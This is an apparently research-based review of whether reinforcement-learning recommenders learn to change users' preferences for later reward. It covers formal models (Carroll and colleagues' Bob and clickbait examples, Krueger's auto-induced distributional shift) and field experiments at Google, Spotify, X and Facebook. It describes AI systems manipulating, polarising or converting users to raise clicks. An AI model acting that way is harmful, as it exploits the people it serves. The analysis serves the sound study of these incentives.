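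Neither reading shows how much reward comes from tampering itself, because the cruder policy also polarises users. About three of its ten random articles come from the side opposed to a partisan user, and each makes her more likely to click on her own side's articles later. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the cruder policy may make a handful of polarising recommendations by chance. A fairer comparison would use a policy that stops showing opposing articles as soon as it identifies the user's side. The gain from tampering would be the difference in reward between the learned policy and that one.

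### Whether opposing content polarises people

The researchers wrote the polarisation rule into the simulation, so the results are not evidence for it. They based the rule partly on a field experiment, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The experiment offered Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week money to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side.

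Republicans assigned to this treatment became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimate was 0.60 points for the 53 who answered every question about the messages correctly. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but that shift could easily be due to chance. Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism or rule out that seeing more political content of any kind had caused the change.

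Later experiments have mostly failed to find such a backfire effect. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) tested for it under conditions that ought to produce it. They asked 639 of their 958 participants to read articles from the opposing side every other day for twelve days. Liberals read far-right sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives read sites such as Mother Jones. These participants' policy views did not become more extreme, even among those with strong political identities. Hostility towards people with different views on some issues rose slightly, but that result disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. As Casas and colleagues point out, six articles are much less exposure than a month of daily messages, so their result does not directly refute the earlier one.

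They also review other work that points the same way. Guess and Coppock ran three experiments and concluded that backfire effects are the exception. In an experiment by Levy, Facebook users who subscribed to news outlets from the other political side became less hostile to that side, but their policy views did not change. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* likewise contrasts the Twitter result with a Facebook experiment that used opposing news. It also finds that, more broadly, social media use tends to increase polarisation in established democracies. The evidence that social media can polarise people is therefore stronger than the evidence for the particular rule in the simulation, which is weak.

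Even the original experiment supports only part of the rule. It found a significant effect only among Republicans, while the simulation polarises both sides equally. It measured policy opinions, not the chance of clicking on a friendly article. It also used about 720 messages over a month, whereas the simulated recommender needs only part of a 30-article session.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that they simplified polarisation. They aimed to test whether a system would use such an effect if it existed, and the rule need not be true for that purpose. If content that people liked strengthened their tastes instead, the same learner could show it from the start, and its policy might look like ordinary personalisation. Tampering is easiest to recognise when the system has to show people things they dislike first, but real cases may lack that sign if the backfire effect is as rare as the later experiments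 suggest.

Kasirzadeh and Evans called for further simulations with deep Q-learning, more sources, longer sessions and users whose interests also change for outside reasons. No one appears to have published a direct replication of this kind. The closest work is *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), which applies deep RL to simulated users whose opinions respond to what a recommender shows them. The learner controls a group of accounts that spread content. Its reward depends on how close users' opinions come to a chosen target, whereas Russell's argument concerns a system that is rewarded for clicks and changes people in the process.

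## Changing preferences and the length of the planning horizon

Kasirzadeh and Evans model what a user will click on after a recommender has changed her preferences, but not how she judges the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose standards of judgement can change, including through the system's influence.

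They open with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

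### A reward function that changes with the person

Carroll and colleagues call their model a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It keeps the states and actions of an ordinary Markov decision process and adds a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything about the person that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two other parts change as a result:

- The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the chance of each next situation s′ and next cognitive state θ′, given the present ones and the system's action a.
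- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same action can score well with a person today and badly with the same person next month.

The paper defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available method of learning her evaluations would produce if applied to her now. Such methods pick up moods and lasting biases along with preferences.

A designer must then decide which cognitive state should score each step. A recommender that counts clicks has already decided, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective real-time reward, one of eight they compare. Over a horizon of H steps it is

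U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_(H−1)(s_(H−1), a_(H−1), s_H)

Determining whether a system changed someone also requires knowing how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, which always does nothing. The natural reward evolution, or natural preference shift in the case of preferences, is the probability distribution over the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under that policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

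Inaction is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views. His evaluations depend on which views he holds:

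| Bob's current views | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Changed | 100 | −100 |

The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still has his original views. Every later one scores 100.

| Horizon (steps) | Show them every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

With a planning horizon of two steps, the exposures cancel out, and leaving Bob alone is still better by 20. With three or more steps, every optimal policy turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so there is an influence incentive. With discounting instead of a fixed horizon, the incentive appears once the discount factor γ exceeds 0.55.

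A stronger objection from the original Bob would only delay this. If he scored the first exposure at −1,000, converting him would become worthwhile at the thirteenth step.

Carroll and colleagues argue that these numbers show converting Bob to be best for him only if we assume that his scores before and after the change are on a common scale. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption, but a system that counts clicks makes it by giving every click the same value.

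### Which Bob to satisfy

Suppose instead that we judge all ten steps by a single set of views. By Bob's original views, doing nothing is worth 100 and constant exposure −1,000. By his changed views, doing nothing is worth −1,000 and constant exposure 1,000. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

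The numbers alone cannot resolve the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about Diana, who is lying tired on her couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but it energises her, and then she wants more. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana, though others would say that the trainer should leave her in peace. Any rule based only on the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, concludes that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

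A system can have an incentive to change a person even when her original and changed selves would both prefer that it do nothing. In another example, doing nothing scores 5 and acting scores 0 in the person's original state. In her changed state, doing nothing scores 25 and acting scores 20. Acting moves her to the changed state and keeps her there, where both scores are higher. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores a total of 50, while acting nine times and then stopping scores 185. A similar pattern would arise in a news app if anxious readers clicked more on every kind of article, including the calm ones they would rather read.

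### When a long horizon guarantees an incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. Their Theorem 1 covers a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two cognitive states, the original θ_A and the changed θ_B. The person moves to θ_B only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and she can never move back.

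Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s and cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) U_RT over h steps, as h → ∞

Let s₀ be the starting situation, s_B the situation just after the change, and Π_A the set of policies that never cause it. The theorem requires a policy π and some ε > 0 such that

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε

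where the maximum is over all π′ in Π_A. If so, real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the changed person can bring in more reward per step than the original person ever could, changing her eventually pays. Reaching the change costs a fixed amount, whereas the gain keeps growing with every further step.

Bob does not quite meet the theorem's no-return condition, because he recovers when left alone. If his change were permanent, the theorem would apply, with a long-run average of 100 compared with 10. His case shows that the condition is not necessary for an incentive, since the system can keep renewing the change.

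If the gain is small, a "sufficiently long" horizon can be very long. In the earlier example, it took more than 500 recommendations to make up for the loss from ten unpopular articles.

### The case for a short horizon

One obvious remedy is to keep the horizon short. A system that counts rewards over only one or two steps does not manipulate Bob. It also cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten steps if its training counts rewards over fewer than ten.

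A short planning horizon can hurt the company. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who stay until they dislike a recommendation. One category of content pleases 79 per cent of the first type and 81 per cent of the second. Another pleases 95 per cent of the first type but only 10 per cent of the second. A myopic system shows the category with the broader appeal and gets about 4 successful recommendations per user. Always showing the other category gets 9.55, although 90 per cent of the second type leave after the first recommendation. The best policy can outperform a myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor. In this example, the longer horizon helps by changing which users stay, while their tastes remain the same.

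*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats both kinds of change together. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but also by making readers' interests more predictable or by driving away readers whose clicks it predicts badly. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by getting drivers to brake.

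Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner if, even with unlimited training, the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise, it is revealed. Making a recommender myopic hides the incentive to change its users but does not remove it, so a later change to the training method can reveal it again.

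### How an outer loop brings the incentive back

In one demonstration, a learner plays a game in which it repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A myopic learner (γ = 0) should therefore always defect, even though constant defection averages −0.5 points per step and constant cooperation averages 0. Ordinary myopic learners did defect.

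Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although each still optimized only for its present reward. Learners that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

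This happened even when the outer loop compared the learners after every step, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated one step ago and to be receiving the benefit. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop made a similar mistake in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially arranged start.

The next experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click on. Showing a type of article increased a user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, with and without the outer loop.

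Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner. Their users' interests and the mix of users changed faster, and interests also changed more overall. The mix typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy alone might explain the larger changes, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop caused more change above 60 per cent accuracy but less at low accuracy.

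Change in users is built into the simulation, so it tests only whether the outer loop increases that change. The result also depends on the mix of users changing faster than the users' interests do.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves each one to a different copy at every step. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve one copy leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with only ten learners.

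In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies become less alike over time, and a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next. They may be right, but the result also weakens the evidence that a revealed incentive caused the extra change. If an incentive was the cause, removing the later benefit of changing an audience should have reduced the effect. The comparison at equal accuracy supports their explanation but does not rule out others.

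### Long-term metrics in a myopic system

A company can also lengthen the horizon through its choice of metric. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that pick whichever item has the highest predicted long-term value, such as watch time over a whole session, as YouTube did in 2016. The system makes one choice at a time and does no explicit planning. But when the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from the latest version of the system, it carries out policy iteration, a standard RL method. If the predictions are accurate, this converges on the policy that RL would have found.

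The earlier video example shows how this happens. Users watch clips for 5 minutes per visit, and they watch the series for 2 minutes the first time and 8 minutes each time afterwards. Suppose the predictor estimates minutes watched over ten visits, and the old system nearly always shows clips.

1. In the first round of data, someone who already follows the series watches for 8 + 9 × 5 = 53 minutes after the system happens to show an episode, and 50 after a clip. For a new user, the totals are 47 and 50. The retrained system shows the series to followers and clips to everyone else.
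2. In the second round, a new user who happens to see an episode becomes a follower and gets more episodes, so her total is 2 + 9 × 8 = 74. After the next retraining, the system shows the series to new users too.

The system has learned to accept a short-term loss for a later gain without planning ahead. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest horizon in its metrics as the system's effective horizon. They add that prediction errors, changing conditions and later filtering of the recommendations could weaken this effect in practice.

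### Clickbait

A truly myopic system can still change its users in ways they would regret. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises immediate reward but makes users lose faith in the recommendations. The following numbers, in clicks per 100 readers, are invented.

| Reader | Clickbait | Honest headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 15 | 10 |
| Disillusioned | 2 | 4 |

Clickbait leaves readers disillusioned, and an honest headline restores their trust. With a horizon of one, the system shows clickbait to trusting readers and honest headlines to disillusioned ones, so it alternates between the two and averages 9.5 clicks per headline. Honest headlines alone would average 10. With a horizon of two, the best plan is an honest headline followed by clickbait, which brings 25 clicks in total, compared with 19 for the reverse order. If the system makes a new two-step plan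 after each headline, it shows only honest headlines, but if it plans for a session that really ends after two headlines, it shows clickbait second.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that YouTube's test of them succeeded. But they suggest that a horizon long enough to reveal the downsides of clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make users addicted, though they don't claim that any service has been shown to do this.

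The right planning horizon therefore depends on how the learner can influence its users. A longer horizon helps when harming users eventually reduces the reward, for example because they lose trust in the system, while a shorter one helps when changing their preferences continues to increase the reward, as in Bob's case.

### Drift without planning

Some changes in preference do not depend on any such calculation. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user with some level of interest in each of 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, a system showed her five items, and she was more likely to click on those that interested her more. For about half the items, a click raised her interest a little and ignoring the item lowered it. For the rest, the effects were reversed.

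They compared five ways of choosing items, listed here from the fastest change in her interests to the slowest:

- The "optimal oracle" knows how strongly each item reinforces interest and shows the strongest five, which maximises clicks in the long run.
- The "oracle" knows her current interests and shows the five items she likes most.
- Thompson sampling, the bandit method that Amazon used, learns from her clicks.
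- UCB, another bandit, gives extra weight to items it has rarely shown.
- The random system shows any five items.

Under every system except the random one, her top interests and the items she saw soon narrowed to the five that reinforced themselves most. Neither bandit had any model of how she might change. Each showed her what she had clicked on, which made her click on it more.

The comparison between the two oracles is the most informative about planning, because both have perfect information. The oracle that optimizes for the long run changed the user's interests much faster than the one that optimizes for the present. Carroll's 2022 work on penalties also compares myopic and RL-trained recommenders, in a separate simulation.

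Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that interest in a repeatedly shown item degenerates if there is always a chance of a further rise above some level of interest, and always a chance of a further fall below it. These mild conditions describe the user rather than the recommender. When they hold, a system with a fixed catalogue can only speed up or slow down the drift, and even random recommendations eventually cause it.

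The best remedies in the study were to keep adding new items at a steady rate and to keep exploring at random. But adding some noise to the oracle sped up the drift, because it led to items that reinforced themselves more strongly than the user's original favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again. The study used no human data, and it is an open question whether real interests behave this way.

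Users might resist by planning ahead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* finds that each type of user has a critical planning horizon. A user who looks further ahead than that can steer the algorithm towards what she really wants. Otherwise, the algorithm effectively aligns her with its own objective.

### Incentives and side effects

Krueger and colleagues say that a myopic learner has no incentive to cause a shift, because a shift can improve only later performance. Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" differently, and count clickbait as an influence incentive even at a horizon of one.

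Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system has an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes the user. An instrumental control incentive, as defined by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, also requires the reward to depend on that change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its random actions may well change people, which would give it an influence incentive but not an instrumental control incentive, because the change does not affect its reward.

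Kasirzadeh and Evans use a comparison with a world where people do not change, which helps distinguish systems that act because they can change people from systems that change people as a side effect. If exposure left Bob's views as they were, each showing would score −100 and a system with a horizon of three would leave him alone, so it converts him because of the change. A system with a horizon of one would show clickbait even if readers never lost their trust, so their disillusionment is a side effect.

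Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are generally less harmful than changes that benefit the system. A reader who has stopped trusting the news is just as badly off if the recommender gained nothing from her distrust. Shortening the planning horizon does not help her, but basing the reward on whether she was glad she had read the article might.

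A system without an incentive to change people also has no incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues often consider such a system preferable to one that preserves preferences, since people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

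## What is known about preference shifts in deployed recommenders

Simulated recommenders learned to shift users' preferences because researchers had designed the simulated users with preferences that could shift. Whether deployed recommenders do the same depends on how far ahead they plan and how much real people's preferences change in response to what they see.

### Reinforcement learning in live services

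Companies applied RL to notifications early, because each one is a simple yes-or-no decision whose harms may appear only later. *Horizon* (2018) describes a Facebook system that decides whether to notify the people who run a page about activity on it. Its training data covered several weeks, so the system could attribute what an administrator did to a notification sent long before. Facebook reported that daily, weekly and monthly metrics improved without any loss of notification quality. LinkedIn trains on past logs, partly because live exploration could badly harm the user's experience, according to *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) reports that LinkedIn fully deployed such a system, though its engineers had trained and tested it within a one-week frame.

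*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test of an RL version of YouTube's recommender. The RL version maximised engagement over several days, whereas the existing one scored videos by the immediate engagement it predicted. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system deployed on YouTube that chooses a whole list of videos to maximise long-term user satisfaction.

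The most detailed recent figures come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that in late 2024 gave a fifth of its users a feed from an RL system that estimates the long-run value of each pairing of viewer and creator. Watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). Kuaishou's engineers attribute the gains to stronger relationships between viewers and creators. That could mean that the system finds creators whom viewers already like, or that it builds attachments that lead to more viewing later.

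Kuaishou has since moved towards a single large model tuned with RL. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) records that, in a one-week test, the best version raised time in the app by 0.54 per cent on the main feed and 1.24 per cent on a lighter version of the app. The company extended the model to about a quarter of its traffic. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the next version increased likes, follows, comments and other interactions by 9.6 to 29.2 per cent, but that views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7 per cent on the main feed and 36.7 per cent on the lighter one. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a steady supply of new items was one of the best ways to slow the drift of users' interests, so this loss could matter to viewers as well as to new creators.

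Pinterest has done similar work. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports significant gains in three- to four-week tests of a method that accounts for the engagement that follows a recommendation.

A horizon of days or weeks may be long enough to make changing a user's tastes worthwhile. In the earlier example, showing a user ten unpopular articles was worthwhile only if the resulting change lasted for more than 500 recommendations. Someone who watches 100 short videos a day gets through 500 in five days.

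Companies also choose among versions of their systems, which can make a myopic system act as if it had a longer horizon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months. Managers use the results, along with other considerations, to decide what to launch. This process resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added to their myopic learners, because it favours any version whose effect on users improves the results before the test ends.

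### Why a change in preferences is hard to see

Clicks depend on what people want and on what a service shows them. Suppose a user clicks on a tenth of the cooking videos and a tenth of the travel videos in her feed. In January the feed contains 50 of each, and she clicks on five of each. In June it contains 90 cooking videos and 10 travel videos, and she clicks on nine and one. Cooking's share of her clicks has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, though her tastes have not changed. Dividing clicks by showings corrects for this only if the videos shown in the two months are comparable. A system that cuts travel videos from 50 to 10 will probably keep the ten she is most likely to click on, so her click rate for travel may go up.

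*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 American election in which researchers reduced the number of posts that participants saw from politically like-minded sources. Participants' total engagement with such posts fell, but they engaged with a larger share of those they still saw. Their interest might therefore seem to have declined or grown, depending on whether one looked only at the total or only at the rate.

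Users also choose much of what they see. If people with extreme views watch extreme videos, the videos may have changed them or they may have gone looking for the videos. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, cite research showing that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Statistical corrections do not reliably separate the two explanations. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts, which let researchers check several methods of estimating long-term effects without randomisation. Sigerson and colleagues report that these methods often gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign. (Carroll's work on penalties, which comes later, estimates preference shifts from logs.)

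Randomised experiments avoid that problem, but they compare one feed with another. They don't show how the same people would have changed without any recommender, which is the most important comparison. Even a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows, may not be a neutral baseline, because an algorithm could have introduced the user to many of those accounts.

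Finally, change may be slow. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models a user's satisfaction as a hidden quantity that changes gradually and is only weakly reflected in noisy behaviour. This makes satisfaction difficult for researchers to measure and difficult for an RL system to learn to influence.

### Users who learned to ignore adverts

Google has some of the clearest evidence that a service can change its users' later behaviour. People who see many poor adverts become less inclined to click on any advert, which Google calls ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how three Google researchers separated this change from the immediate effect of showing different adverts.

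The researchers showed new adverts to one group of users and the old ones to another, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same adverts. Any difference in clicking during this second period had to come from what people had learned in the first. To track the change as it happened, the researchers also showed the new adverts each day to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old ones. They could then compare this sample with the long-term group, which saw the same kind of adverts that day but had already been seeing them for some time.

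*Focus on the Long-Term* reports that people's clicking on adverts moved gradually towards a new level, higher or lower depending on the quality of the adverts they had seen. The paper measures quality by the relevance of the advert and the page it leads to.

An invented example shows why a short test would mislead. A page with two adverts, each clicked by 3 per cent of visitors, gets 6 clicks per 100 visits. Adding a third advert at first lowers the rate for each to 2.5 per cent, which still brings 7.5 clicks. If visitors then learn to ignore adverts and the rate falls to 1.8 per cent, the page gets 5.4 clicks, fewer than it got with two adverts. Google found strong long-term effects on smartphones and cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half over two years. It says the change was good for both users and the business.

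The experiment measured behaviour, and the change was probably more in what people expected from adverts than in what they wanted. No algorithm learned to cause this change; engineers measured it and then changed the system's objective to account for it. Counting long-term effects helped users here because annoying them eventually cost Google money. Hohnhold and colleagues add that their models do not cover changes to the page's design, which they found much harder to predict. Design changes are also the most likely to influence users through defaults or framing.

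Other companies have seen short-term effects reverse. Facebook applied fewer of its ranking rules for demoting low-quality posts, including clickbait, to a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. This resembles the earlier example of readers who lose trust in headlines. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

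Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered such reversals rare. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. This suggests that reversals are rare within two months, but Facebook's result took longer to emerge. The tests also tracked outcomes that matter to the business, so they would not detect a change in users that kept engagement high.

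### Two weeks of personalised podcasts

A Spotify experiment came closer to testing users' taste. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, one group saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music listening. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country.

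Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9 per cent, mostly because more people tried a podcast. Among those who listened, the variety of categories each person heard, measured by Shannon entropy, was 11.5 per cent lower, while what people heard differed more from one listener to another. Some of the effect appeared in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, where streams rose by 10.5 per cent and individual variety was 3.3 per cent lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences.

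Any such change appears to have been brief. Once the experiment ended, both groups received the same treatment, as in Google's second period, and the differences between them shrank quickly or disappeared. The later weeks are less informative because Spotify launched the personalised recommendations for everyone in late May. Podcasts also became less prominent in the app, so people with a new taste for them had fewer reminders.

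The network made its picks before the experiment and did not update them. The picks were meant to match existing tastes, and the network had no opportunity to learn that changing those tastes might improve its results. Two weeks of listening is also too short to show the effects of years of personalised recommendations.

### Engagement against stated preference

What people engage with can differ from what they say they want, even if a recommender never changes anyone's preferences. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed them in random order and asked the user about each tweet.

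The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users were slightly more likely overall to say they wanted to see the tweets it chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but less likely to say so about the political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so engagement appears to diverge from stated preference for political tweets in particular.

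The survey results are evidence of bias exploitation more than of a preference shift. If people's answers reflect their considered judgement, some of the algorithm's engagement came from political tweets that they would rather not have seen. But people may give answers that sound respectable, and they rated about 20 tweets in a row, which people don't normally do on Twitter. The survey also recorded stated preferences at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the algorithm had influenced them.

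When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility decreased. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so stated preferences can be partisan too.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Their feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In other experiments, reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarisation either. People often cite these results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

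*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reverse change. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers paid people to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
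|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first two figures for switching on are statistically significant. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists, and fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative accounts, so a chronological feed would have shown them 60 per cent more posts by conservatives. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts. If the same thing happened on Facebook, removing the algorithm in 2020 would have left much of its earlier influence in place.

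The comparison is imperfect because people who had already chosen a chronological feed may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. Reweighting the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education did not change the results.

Following an account is a lasting choice about what to see, so this is perhaps the best field evidence that an algorithm can shift something like a preference. But it does not confirm Russell's argument, because the political shift could be a side effect of X's algorithm promoting posts that attracted a lot of engagement. The experiment gives no evidence that users engaged more because their views had become more conservative, or that the algorithm had learned to shift their views to increase engagement.

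Researchers can also cause a shift deliberately. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. Five alternative rankings promoted posts such as constructive comments or news from a range of reliable sources. On average, they reduced an index of hostility between political camps by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

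This was one of ten preregistered outcomes and was significant only at the 5 per cent level, so on its own it would be weak evidence. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the separate experiment that moved hostile posts on X found a similar effect of 2.1 points. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so a change that researchers consider good may not please the people it affects.

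The alternative rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32. If X was trying to maximise time on its website, its algorithm had not found the best policy. This is a reason not to assume that real recommenders exploit every available means of increasing engagement, including changing their users.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube so they could control recommendations more tightly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments they ran on it with 8,883 participants. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For one group, two of the four took the same side as the last video, and for the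 other group three did. People watched for about 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But people picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points because the options had changed, so the difference in viewing is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

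Attitudes to the two policies hardly changed. The researchers could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The choice of first video did affect moderates' views, so the survey could register a change. In a fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people videos that became steadily more extreme, and again found no substantial effect.

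### A learned shift that nobody has isolated

No public study isolates a preference shift that a deployed RL system learned to produce. Companies have made the right comparison by testing RL against another system, but they reported engagement instead of measuring what users want. The studies below measure changes in people or their stated wishes, but none tests whether an algorithm learned to change people to get a later reward.

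| Study | Main outcome | Period | What determined the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohnhold and colleagues | Behaviour | About three months | Engineers' changes to adverts |
| Holtz and colleagues | Behaviour | Two weeks | Fixed predictions of taste |
| Milli and colleagues | Stated preferences | One moment | Engagement ranking |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Attitudes and accounts followed | Seven weeks | X's own algorithm |
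| Stray and colleagues | Attitudes | Up to six months | Researchers' rankings |
| Liu and colleagues | Attitudes and viewing | About 23 minutes | Researchers' recommendations |

Small and null effects may mean that recommendations have little influence on people. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect even with recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, although many persuasion experiments find effects after a minute or two of exposure. The effects found at Spotify faded within weeks. Stray and colleagues think their six-month study was long enough for users to adjust fully, since industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. If these results are typical, an RL system would gain little from attempts to change its users and would do better by satisfying their existing tastes.

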